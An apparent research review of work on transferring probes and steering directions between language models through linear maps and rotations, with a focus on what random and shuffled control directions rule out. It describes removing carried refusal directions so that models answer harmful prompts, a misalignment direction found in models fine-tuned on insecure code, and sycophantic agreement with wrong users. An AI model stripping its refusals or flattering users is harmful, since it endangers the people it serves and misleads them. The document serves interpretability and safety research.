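Suppose model A stores two numbers as (x, y) and model B stores them as (x, 10y). The steering direction (1, 1) in A becomes (1, 10) in B, because the same change in y is ten times as large there. The probe (1, 1), which computes x + y in A, becomes (1, 0.1) in B, which gives the same score because x + 0.1 × 10y = x + y. If we converted the probe using the rule for steering directions, it would become (1, 10) and compute x + 100y, which depends almost entirely on y. The two rules agree when the map from A to B is a rotation, because a rotation's transpose is also its inverse.

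The choice of rule can matter a great deal in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into their Gemma model with the correct rule for probes, they kept 86 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of Gemma's native probes. With the steering rule, the figure was between −10 and 17 percent. Steering directions also worked better with their own rule in all twelve comparisons.

A difference between class averages is a special case because mapping it from model A to model B gives approximately the difference between the same two averages in B. The mapped vector can therefore replace B's own mean difference as either a probe or a steering direction.

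### Early transfers between language models

The technique comes from model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used to join parts of two image classifiers. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined language models from the same family and also transferred whole SAEs from small models to larger ones. They joined the models with linear maps with offsets, trained in both directions at once with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

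When GPT-2 small began processing the text and GPT-2 medium finished, the combined model predicted about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Joining Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B worked less well, with a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone and 2.36 for the larger. A linear map can therefore lose a lot of information even between models in the same family.

Probes trained on Pythia-70m were about as accurate on Pythia-160m as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself, averaged over eight classification tasks. Steering results varied more. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a Gemma-2 model answer in another language and applied them to a different model. Some worked about as well as directions found in that model itself, while others hardly worked at all, and results were better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred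 less well.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, the activations at some layer of one are approximately a linear function, plus an offset, of those at some layer of the other. They suppose that both models draw on one universal set of features and that each projects those features into its own smaller space. If the same features are active to the same degree in both models, a linear map would connect the two sets of activations.

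Bello and colleagues carried steering directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and measured how strongly the larger model favoured one answer to a multiple-choice question over another. The results correlated closely with those from directions found in the larger model itself on most tasks, and the differences were small. The correlation is weak evidence, because the same model answered the same questions in both cases, so its answers would correlate somewhat even if the carried direction did nothing. They also added the map's offset to the carried direction, although the offset should cancel. They note that Oozeer and colleagues, working at the same time, had mixed or negative results with linear maps and relied mostly on a nonlinear one.

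In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred labels as well as steering directions between model families. Their "concept atlas" was an SAE on Gemma-2-2B whose 16,000 entries already had written descriptions. They ran the atlas and a second model on 500,000 passages of general text, fitted a map between the two, and used it to turn atlas entries such as "London" into steering directions for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama models. They measured how much steering increased the share of outputs that a language model judged to express the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible increase.

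A rotation scored about 24 percent in GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 27 to 55 percent at single layers of a Llama model. Steering several Llama layers at once raised the score to 85 percent. Random directions scored 1 to 8 percent, and ordinary linear regression did little better, at 3 to 7 percent. Ridge regression has worked well elsewhere, so the problem was probably fitting a regression to thousands of rarely active SAE entries, not linear maps in general. A failed transfer may therefore show only that the researcher chose a poor mapping method.

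### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) asked why some transfers succeed and others fail. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs. They repeated the main experiments five times with fresh prompts and fresh random directions.

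They carried three tools, all built from differences between averages:

- **A refusal direction**, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it to the target model and counted refusals of 64 other harmless prompts.
- **A correctness direction**, from 50 questions, which points from wrong answers towards right ones. They used it to choose answers on two tests, ARC (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).
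- **A sentiment probe**, from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

The refusal experiment excluded Mistral-7B as a target because its native direction barely works. It tested each remaining target at the lowest strength at which the target's native direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts.

The basic map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Other maps added prompts like the ones the tool was built from, such as harmful and harmless instructions, but without telling the map which were which. The choice of data made a large difference:

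| Data used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy compared with native probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 points |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 points |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 points |
| Mathematics questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 points |

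Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the map's data was enough to raise recovery of refusal from 54 to 102 percent. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computers and steered it with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs as usual with the basic map, but when the map's data included task prompts, it replied "I can't help with that information", the same reply it gave under its native direction.

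Random directions, and random source directions sent through the basic map, recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect and left the sentiment probe within 3 points of chance. They scored below zero on the correctness tests, because E₀ there is the target's accuracy when it picks the answer it assigns the highest probability, and picking answers with a random direction is less accurate. In Syed's 2026 study of a misalignment direction, by contrast, random directions changed behaviour about as much as the carried one.

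When the map's training data included task prompts, model size and family made little difference for refusal. Recovery averaged 102 percent both within and between families, and it was 101 percent when a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one. With the basic map, average recovery varied widely by target model, from 12 percent in Qwen2.5-7B to 81 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The correctness and sentiment tools also carried over between instruction-tuned models and base models, which have had no such tuning, although ARC recovery was again lower.

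The 102 percent figure applies to one steering strength per target. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 67 percent with the basic map and 95 percent with task prompts, so the carried direction was slightly weaker overall than the native one.

### Why the map's data matter

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by coverage, meaning how well the map's data vary along the direction that the researcher wants to carry. Ridge regression learns nothing about directions in which its data do not vary. Along each principal direction of the data, it passes on only the fraction

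s / (s + λ)

where s is the sum of the squared deviations of A's activations along that direction.

Suppose λ is 1, the two models differ only by a rotation, and A's refusal direction is (1, 1) along two principal directions of the map's data. If s is 99 along the first and 0.25 along the second, the map keeps 0.99 of the first component and 0.2 of the second, giving (0.99, 0.2). Rescaling corrects the length but leaves the direction off by 34 degrees. If extra prompts raise the second s to 99, the map gives (0.99, 0.99), which has the correct direction.

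The coverage score c is the direction's length after this shrinking divided by its length before. It is 0.71 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Computing it requires no labels from the target.

To make the argument general, suppose the two models' activations obey y = xA + b plus random noise, both on the map's data and on the prompts that define the tool. Let δ be the tool in the source model. The native tool is then δA on average, and the carried one differs from it by

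−λ δ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ A

The angle θ between them satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is 1 if A is a rotation and larger if A shrinks the tool more than it shrinks other directions. With full coverage the error disappears. With poor coverage the bound may be no help. The average score for refusal under the basic map was 0.88, and at that level the bound says nothing once κ is above about 2.1. It also assumes a linear relation between the models, so it cannot show that one exists.

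In the experiments, coverage had roughly a threshold effect. Refusal directions with coverage scores of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, while those with scores below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. Coverage also explains the low ARC result. The basic map's data included 600 ARC questions, but none was followed by a possible answer, which is the form the correctness direction uses.

The score is much less useful for telling which models correspond. Among pairs that all used the basic map, its correlation with refusal recovery was −0.05, so most of the overall relationship comes from comparing good training data with bad. To choose between source models, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target's activations with mapped ones on ordinary questions and measured how much the target's predictions changed. Picking the source that changed its predictions least raised refusal recovery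 under the basic map from 54 to 67 percent, compared with 80 percent for the best choice in hindsight.

Poor coverage may also account for earlier reports that maps fail outside the subject they were fitted on. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on a single domain, the maps explained 48 percent of the variance in new prompts from that domain, but did far worse on other domains than guessing the average activation. A map fitted on all nine domains did about as well in each domain as the map fitted on that domain alone. The models' representations had an average CKA of 0.84 at middle depth, compared with 0.01 when the prompts were shuffled, so a map between two models can still fail on unfamiliar prompts even when their representations are very similar overall.

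### When the map can rebuild the native direction

Recovery of 102 percent looks like stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than 54 percent, but it may be weaker. Imagine that the map's data include the very prompts that define the refusal direction, and that the map fits them exactly. An unpenalised map usually can if there are fewer prompts than dimensions. It then sends each of A's activations to B's activation on the same prompt, so it also sends A's averages to B's averages:

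(x̄_harmful − x̄_harmless) W = ȳ_harmful − ȳ_harmless

The right-hand side is B's native direction. This would work even if the activations from A were random numbers, because the map would have learned B's answer for each prompt.

Armstrong and colleagues' result is better than this extreme case because they kept the defining prompts out of the map's data, so the map had to work on new prompts. But the task prompts came from the same collections and contained the same two kinds of instruction. If A separated harmful from harmless instructions in any way, the map could learn where B represents each kind, even if A had no refusal mechanism.

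Two of their results suggest that this happened to some extent. First, a refusal direction built inside the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97 percent, so those prompts contained nearly everything needed without the source. Second, Mistral-7B's native direction made it refuse only 20 percent of harmless prompts, yet with the full set of 512 task prompts, all 500 runs recovered at least 67 percent, including those that used Mistral as the source. A direction that barely makes its own model refuse can therefore make others refuse. Mistral may represent harmfulness clearly without acting on it, in which case the map turned a direction for harmfulness into one for refusal.

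Armstrong and colleagues interpret the transfer as evidence that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. The basic map supports that interpretation better than the successful map does. It was trained on ordinary questions, so it could learn much less about what B does with harmful requests, and random source directions sent through it had no effect. Its 54 percent recovery suggests that the models have something in common, although this could still be a shared representation of harmfulness rather than a shared refusal mechanism.

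The other two tools are harder to rebuild from unlabelled prompts. Armstrong and colleagues tried using the direction in which the target's activations varied most on the same prompts. On sentiment it was 22 points less accurate than the native probe, and on ARC it did worse than using no direction. The carried tools did far better, so they supplied something that the target's unlabelled activations did not reveal. But part of that was the source's labels. For sentiment, the labels describe the reviews rather than either model, and a researcher who still has the labelled reviews can run the target on them and build a native probe. The results from the basic map are again more useful as evidence of correspondence. They are fairly good for TruthfulQA and sentiment, but for ARC the 95 percent interval ran from −23 to 46 percent.

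### Maps fitted only on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fitting their maps only on neutral text, 12,800 passages from Wikipedia. They carried probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. With six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, there were twelve comparisons.

A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so carried and native probes were compared only on the part of their AUROC above 0.5. For example, if a native probe scores 0.97 and a carried one 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85 percent. The carried probes actually kept 81 to 91 percent. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of the native effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

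This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be used to change their behaviour, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and near that ceiling a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the classes while its score drops only slightly. When Sadeghi and Becker used a measure of separation without a ceiling, carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent of their separation and beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The comparisons also share models, so they are not independent. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

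Part of the loss in steering may come from the map. It explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, a drop consistent with the coverage account. Better coverage might improve steering, but adding texts about the concept would bring back the problem of rebuilding the native direction. Adding them is reasonable when building a useful tool, but needs more care when testing for correspondence.

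Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern with directions for a third concept, whether a model could answer a factual question. Probes carried into another model kept 89 to 96 percent of their above-chance performance. Steering towards "unknown" makes a model abstain instead of giving a low-confidence wrong answer, and carried directions had only 30 to 79 percent of the effect of the model's own directions.

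A carried direction can work without resembling the native one. Sentiment directions carried into Gemma from the other two models had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's native direction, no better than directions computed from shuffled labels, but they still had about 70 percent of the native steering effect. Most of Gemma's native direction lies along dimensions that have little to do with sentiment, so a direction can differ from it in those dimensions and still steer the model the right way. Researchers who compared only the angles would have missed this transfer.

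A rotation is a stricter test than ridge regression of whether two models arrange their concepts alike. Rotations fitted on the same neutral text carried probes about as well as ridge regression in ten of the twelve comparisons, but did worse in the two sentiment comparisons into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not test steering with a rotation.

### Rotations fitted on words

Murphy and Brostow did test steering with rotations, and they used a different kind of data to fit them. They started from the Jacobian lens, a method that gives every word its own direction at a chosen layer. Let J be the average derivative of the model's final activations with respect to its activations at that layer. If u_t is the vector that the model uses to score word t as its output, the word's direction is

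v_t = Jᵀu_t

A small push along v_t raises the model's score for that word, at that position or later, more than a push of the same size in any other direction. Together, these vectors make up what Murphy and Brostow call the model's J-space. Each vector comes from a particular word and its effect on the output, so a researcher does not have to guess its label.

In one experiment, a rotation was fitted between two models' vectors for 6,000 words, then used to carry the vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. None of the 300 shared a stem with the first set. This was done for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. The fitting did not use the target model's vectors for the test words, so the rotation could not simply have stored them.

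Murphy and Brostow judged carried directions by their side effects. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They compared how the carried and native directions changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. At middle depth, the changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 when a rotation carried the direction, 0.85 with the best unrestricted linear map, and about zero with a rotation fitted on shuffled words. In later layers, the correlation was 0.72 with the rotation and 0.78 with the linear map. The rotation's correlation was therefore about 92 percent of the linear map's at both depths.

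Part of this agreement comes from the models' output vectors, not their intermediate layers. A linear map fitted on the vectors u_t alone reached 0.68 at both depths. The layers' contribution is much clearer earlier in the network, at 20 to 33 percent of the depth, where the linear map reached about 0.85 with J and at most 0.48 without it.

The theorems about next-token prediction guarantee only a general linear map, so they don't explain why a rotation comes so close. Murphy and Brostow point to normalisation, the step in which each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so a later layer can still undo it after this step. Stretching one axis changes the length by a different factor for each input, which no fixed linear layer can undo. Normalisation therefore fixes the angles within each model. It does not explain why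 two models would have the same angles, and replacing it in a small image classifier did not make rotations perform worse relative to linear maps.

The same approach worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. When they added the result to one half of a picture of two dogs, the model identified an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, this method changed the answer for only the chosen half in 92 percent of tests. Qwen's own vectors succeeded every time, and vectors rotated by a shuffled map never did.

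Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. They fitted each rotation on just under 600 class names, excluding close relatives of the 120 classes they used for testing. A direction from a language model raised the right class's score, relative to the other classes, by an average of 3.10 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds about twentyfold. A shuffled rotation raised it by 0.06. Directions from the classifiers steered language models by a similar amount, and the average effect was positive both ways for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model.

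This is some of the best evidence that separately trained models share directions with similar effects, because the two kinds of model shared neither an architecture for text nor any training data. But the carried directions had only 23 percent of the native effect in the classifiers and 20 percent in the language models. About two-thirds of the increase in a class's score also went to closely related classes, and the intended class came out ahead of all its relatives in 47 percent of tests, compared with 29 percent by chance. A carried direction for a breed of dog might therefore push the classifier towards dogs in general more than towards that breed.

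The match also depended on how the vision models were trained. Murphy and Brostow tried DINO models, which learn from images without labels, and added a simple classifier on top. These models' activations align with those of language models, but their J-spaces matched the language models' J-spaces less well than the J-spaces of networks with random layers did. A researcher who looked only at the activations would have expected the steering directions to correspond too.

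## Shared signals that failed a causal control

A direction transferred from one model can change a second model's behaviour even if the two share nothing relevant, because a random perturbation might have the same effect. A probe can also transfer between models when neither uses the information it detects. Two studies from 2026 found agreement between models that seemed to confirm a shared signal, but the signal failed when the researchers intervened on it.

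### A misalignment direction in four models

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on one narrow task starts to misbehave elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported a single direction for this behaviour within the Qwen2.5 family. They extracted it from one fine-tuned model and used it to remove the misbehaviour from others fine-tuned differently. Gupta and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same original tend to keep closely aligned activations, so finding a common direction within one family doesn't show that unrelated models would share it.

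Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a direction across model families. Syed fine-tuned four small models, one from each of the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the same set of about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then gave each model 115 prompts, most of which had nothing to do with programming. Syed measured "code spillover", the number of replies that contained code, code-like text or references to insecure programming. Each original model produced 4 such replies, and the fine-tuned versions produced between 43 and 76. Unwanted code is not harmful in itself, so "misalignment" may be too strong a name for a direction that controls it.

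Syed found the direction by subtracting the original model's average last-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. It separated the two sets of activations with 99.6 percent accuracy in every model, but Syed measured this on the same prompts used to find the direction.

Fine-tuning on any data might leave a direction like this. As a control, Syed trained another copy of Qwen on secure code with identical settings. The direction separated the activations no better than chance, with an effect size of 0.0, compared with 95.5 for insecure code. An effect of exactly zero is odd, because training should shift a model's activations at least slightly, so it would be worth checking whether the secure-code training changed the model at all. Syed also ran the control on only one of the four models and measured only activations, so it doesn't show whether training on secure code would also make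 a model put code in its replies.

Subtracting a model's own direction cut spillover by 21 to 51 replies. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal directions of the same length changed it by at most 2. Gemma was borderline, because one of the four random directions Syed tried there cut spillover at least half as much as Gemma's own.

Syed then fitted ridge maps between the models and carried each direction into the other three. Six of the twelve carried directions changed spillover by at most one reply. The other six look like successes until one reads the last three columns, where a control "fails" if it achieves at least half of the carried direction's reduction:

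| Source and target | Reduction from carried direction | Reduction from target's own direction | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 43 | 38 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Qwen to Llama | 46 | 51 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Gemma to Llama | 23 | 51 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Qwen to Ministral | 25 | 38 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Gemma to Ministral | 20 | 38 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
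| Ministral to Llama | 13 | 51 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Gemma's direction would score 113 percent in Qwen if judged by recovery alone, but a random direction achieved at least half of the same reduction. The smallest effect may be partly noise. Spillover differed by 5 to 11 replies between two unsteered runs of the same fine-tuned model, so a control could fail in the last row by chance. This is less likely for the larger effects, since a random direction had to remove at least 23 replies for the control to fail in the second row.

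Syed concludes that steering across families suppresses the behaviour by disrupting the target model generally, and recommends using directions transferred from another model to detect misaligned models but not to correct them. The evidence for detection is somewhat better. In eleven of the twelve model pairs, the transferred direction distinguished fine-tuned activations from original ones with 72 to 93 percent accuracy, whereas a random direction would put the two in the wrong order half the time. But Syed tested random directions only for steering, so how well they work as detectors is unknown. Detection accuracy also failed to predict the effect of steering. Llama's direction was 93 percent accurate in Gemma, with a confidence interval from 8 to 97 percent, but had no effect on Gemma's behaviour.

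### A correctness signal that models hardly used

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 models from eight families on 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. Most of the analysis covers 14 of the models. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then used the probe to predict a second model's successes.

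Usama and Chang's probe was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when they shuffled the labels. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the gain was only about three percentage points, which they call modest. The probe beat this baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models.

A gain of this size doesn't require any representation of correctness. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the problems in one benchmark and 40 percent in another of equal size. Always predicting success would be right 60 percent of the time, while a probe that only recognises the benchmark, and predicts success on the first and failure on the second, would be right 70 percent of the time. Testing the probe within each benchmark would control for this. Usama and Chang also don't describe a map between the models' activation spaces, although a probe fitted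 to one model can't be applied directly to another of a different width.

To find out whether the models use the signal, Usama and Chang removed the directions the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. In the first test, on problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 percent of answers changed. There were only five such problems, so if every model attempted all five, this is about one answer in 70. The second test used eight models and the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, but tested each model only on those it had answered correctly. An average of 5.5 percent of answers changed, ranging from 3 to 7 percent across models. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it.

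They acknowledge that the first test had little power and that the signal might not be linear. They also did not remove random directions for comparison, so even the 5.5 percent could be damage that removing any direction would cause. That would strengthen their conclusion. But answers to easy problems are hard to overturn, and a signal about likely success may not affect which answer a model gives. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but wrong answers rarely became right. An experiment that counted only corrected answers would have missed most of that effect.

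Usama and Chang's similarity scores also fit poorly with the idea that models converge because they understand the problems. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap followed the same pattern. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods work in mathematics, so models that succeed must resemble each other. This explanation is similar to the contravariance argument, but they proposed it after seeing the results and say it needs independent validation.

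Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. Similar prompts tend to produce similar activations even in untrained networks, so a high raw score is poor evidence that models have learned the same things. Trained models might share less structure overall yet still agree on properties that no untrained network represents.

Usama and Chang also conclude that interpretability findings about early layers should generalise, but findings about late layers should not. They report an average CKA of 0.875 before the layer at which a probe first predicts correctness better than chance, and 0.274 after it. This drop needs confirmation, because the same paper reports 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. Murphy and Brostow compared models' activations for 1,456 words and found a CKA of 0.76 between language-model families at 87 percent of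 the models' depth.

### What each control direction rules out

Both studies depend on what the researcher uses for comparison, and a random direction is only one option. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, audited a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They had built it by averaging the differences between the activations for paired texts. They compared it with 320 control directions of each of three kinds:

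| Control direction | Rival explanation that it tests | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls, as a share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | Any push would do this | 56% |
| Random within the eight dimensions where activations vary most | Any push along the model's main directions would do this | 91% |
| Rebuilt from the same pairs, each reversed or not at random | The texts and the averaging would do this without the labels | 97% |

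None of the controls in the first two groups matched the real direction's average effect, but four in the third group exceeded it. By the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance, the direction passed the first two comparisons on average effect and failed the third. Their full criterion also required it to beat the controls on the test items where it did worst. It failed that part in all three comparisons, although they had not established how often a good direction would pass it. Fully random directions had 26.5 percent of the real effect on average, so zero is the wrong baseline.

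The third control can be too strict, because reversing pairs at random may leave much of the original direction in place. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two texts in pair i, and u the unit vector along the average difference. With random signs, the component along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ · u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square and n is the number of pairs. The whole vector has a length of about rms‖dᵢ‖/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the cosine similarity between a shuffled direction and the real one has a standard deviation of about

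A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms‖dᵢ‖

If all the pairs differed along exactly the same line, A would be 1, and every shuffled control would be the real direction or its opposite. Adding more pairs would not change this. In Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled controls had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it had similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Those four may have worked because they were nearly the same as the real direction.

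Orthogonal directions add almost nothing to random ones as a control, because random directions are already nearly orthogonal to the real one in a model with thousands of dimensions. In Qwen3-14B, their cosine similarities with the real direction had a standard deviation of only 0.014. When a direction carried over from another model passes one of these controls and fails the other, as Gemma's did in Qwen, the likely cause is variation between individual draws. Testing many draws reduces this problem. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) compares a direction for a user's intent with 48 random ones, none of which matched its effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a single random direction, which lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths, although the real direction still had a clearly larger effect.

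The size of the intervention also matters, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts if it is more sensitive along one of them. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled the directions so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, much as Sadeghi and Becker did.

Transferring a direction to another model requires an additional control, because the map between the models might turn any direction into one that influences the target model's behavior. Armstrong and colleagues checked for this by mapping random directions from the source model, and Murphy and Brostow checked for it by fitting maps to shuffled words.

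A direction can pass all these controls and still be mislabeled. Luo and colleagues checked the labels of directions from Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by testing each direction both when the user was wrong and when the user was right. They scored answers in two ways, which made four tests across the two models. In all four, the direction raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, which is the result a researcher would normally report. In three of them it also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right, which suggests that it made the model contradict people in general.

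A direction can fail these tests even in the model it came from. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours, and the real directions substantially outperformed random, label-shuffled and side-effect-matched controls. But in *CogBias* (2026), directions for reducing cognitive biases were not significantly better than orthogonal ones in any of eight combinations of direction and model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a direction for a particular task had a normalised effect of 0.54 in a Qwen model. A random direction reached only 0.18, which on its own would have suggested that the effect was specific, but three directions built for comparison reached 0.61 to 0.67.

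### Why the controls failed for Syed and held for Armstrong

Syed's random directions did at least half as well as the carried ones, whereas those of Armstrong and colleagues reproduced at most 1 percent of the native effect on refusal. The two studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Syed | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | Less code in replies | More refusals, and in a separate test fewer |
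| Data for the map | 115 prompts | 5,400 ordinary questions, with or without task prompts |
| Layer steered | Last | Halfway through most models when adding refusal, every layer when removing it |
| Tokens steered | Last token of the prompt | Every token |
| Length of the added vector | As the map produced it | Set from the target's own activations |
| Model size | 1 to 3 billion parameters | 1 to 72 billion parameters |

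**Model size** is the best-tested explanation, and it looks unlikely. Armstrong's study included three of Syed's four models, in their versions from before the insecure-code training. The two smallest targets in Armstrong's study, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, recovered about 100 percent of the refusal effect when the map's data included task prompts. However, Armstrong and colleagues cite a report by Agarwal that steering across architectures gets worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, so size may matter for other behaviours.

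**The data used to fit the map** affect what a carried direction can do, as Armstrong and colleagues showed by varying them. Syed's 115 prompts cannot cover all of the thousand or more dimensions in each model, so the maps may have lost whatever was specific to the source direction. Nobody has tested this by refitting Syed's maps on more data. A poor map could explain why the carried direction did no better than a random one, but not why random directions worked so well. In Armstrong's study, directions carried by a poor map had almost no effect.

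Suppressing a behaviour may be easier than inducing one, since far more changes to a model will disrupt a behaviour than will produce it. Syed's other results fit this idea. Adding the directions to the original models raised spillover from 4 to 14 replies in Qwen and not at all in the other three. But random directions matched in length to a model's own direction barely suppressed anything in three of the four models, so the ease of suppression can't be the whole explanation.

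Armstrong and colleagues also tested suppression, by removing refusal. An automated safety classifier flagged 33 to 54 percent of replies to harmful prompts as unsafe when they removed a carried direction, compared with 53 percent for the native direction and 6 to 8 percent for random directions or no intervention. This only partly tests the explanation, because the random control was much easier to pass than Syed's, which subtracted a whole vector. Armstrong and colleagues deleted only the activations' component along each direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that component is usually very small for a random direction, so deleting it changes almost nothing. A closer comparison would subtract random vectors of full length from a model that refuses.

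**The layer** is a possible explanation with a plausible mechanism, but it is mostly conjecture. After the last layer, no attention heads remain to carry a change to other positions, so a change at the last token of the prompt can directly affect only the first token of the reply. If changing that first token is enough to stop the model from opening with code, many different directions might succeed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* offers some support, because its comparison directions began to affect answers only at late depths. But Murphy and Brostow's carried directions still clearly beat shuffled ones at 87 percent of the depth, and most of Syed's own-model directions passed their controls at the last layer. Armstrong and colleagues never added a direction at the last layer, and they removed refusal at every layer at once, so their results don't isolate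 what happens at the last layer.

**The length of the added vector** is another untested explanation, and it fits the most puzzling contrast in Syed's data. In Llama, random directions as long as Llama's own changed at most 2 replies, while a random direction matched to the one carried from Qwen changed at least 23 at the same layer. As Syed describes the procedure, the carried vector keeps whatever length the map gives it. It could therefore be much longer than the native one, and a long enough vector may change the first token whatever its direction. Syed counted only steering that left the replies coherent, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because a reply can stay coherent after its opening changes. Rescaling the carried directions and their controls to the native length would test it without new fine-tuning.
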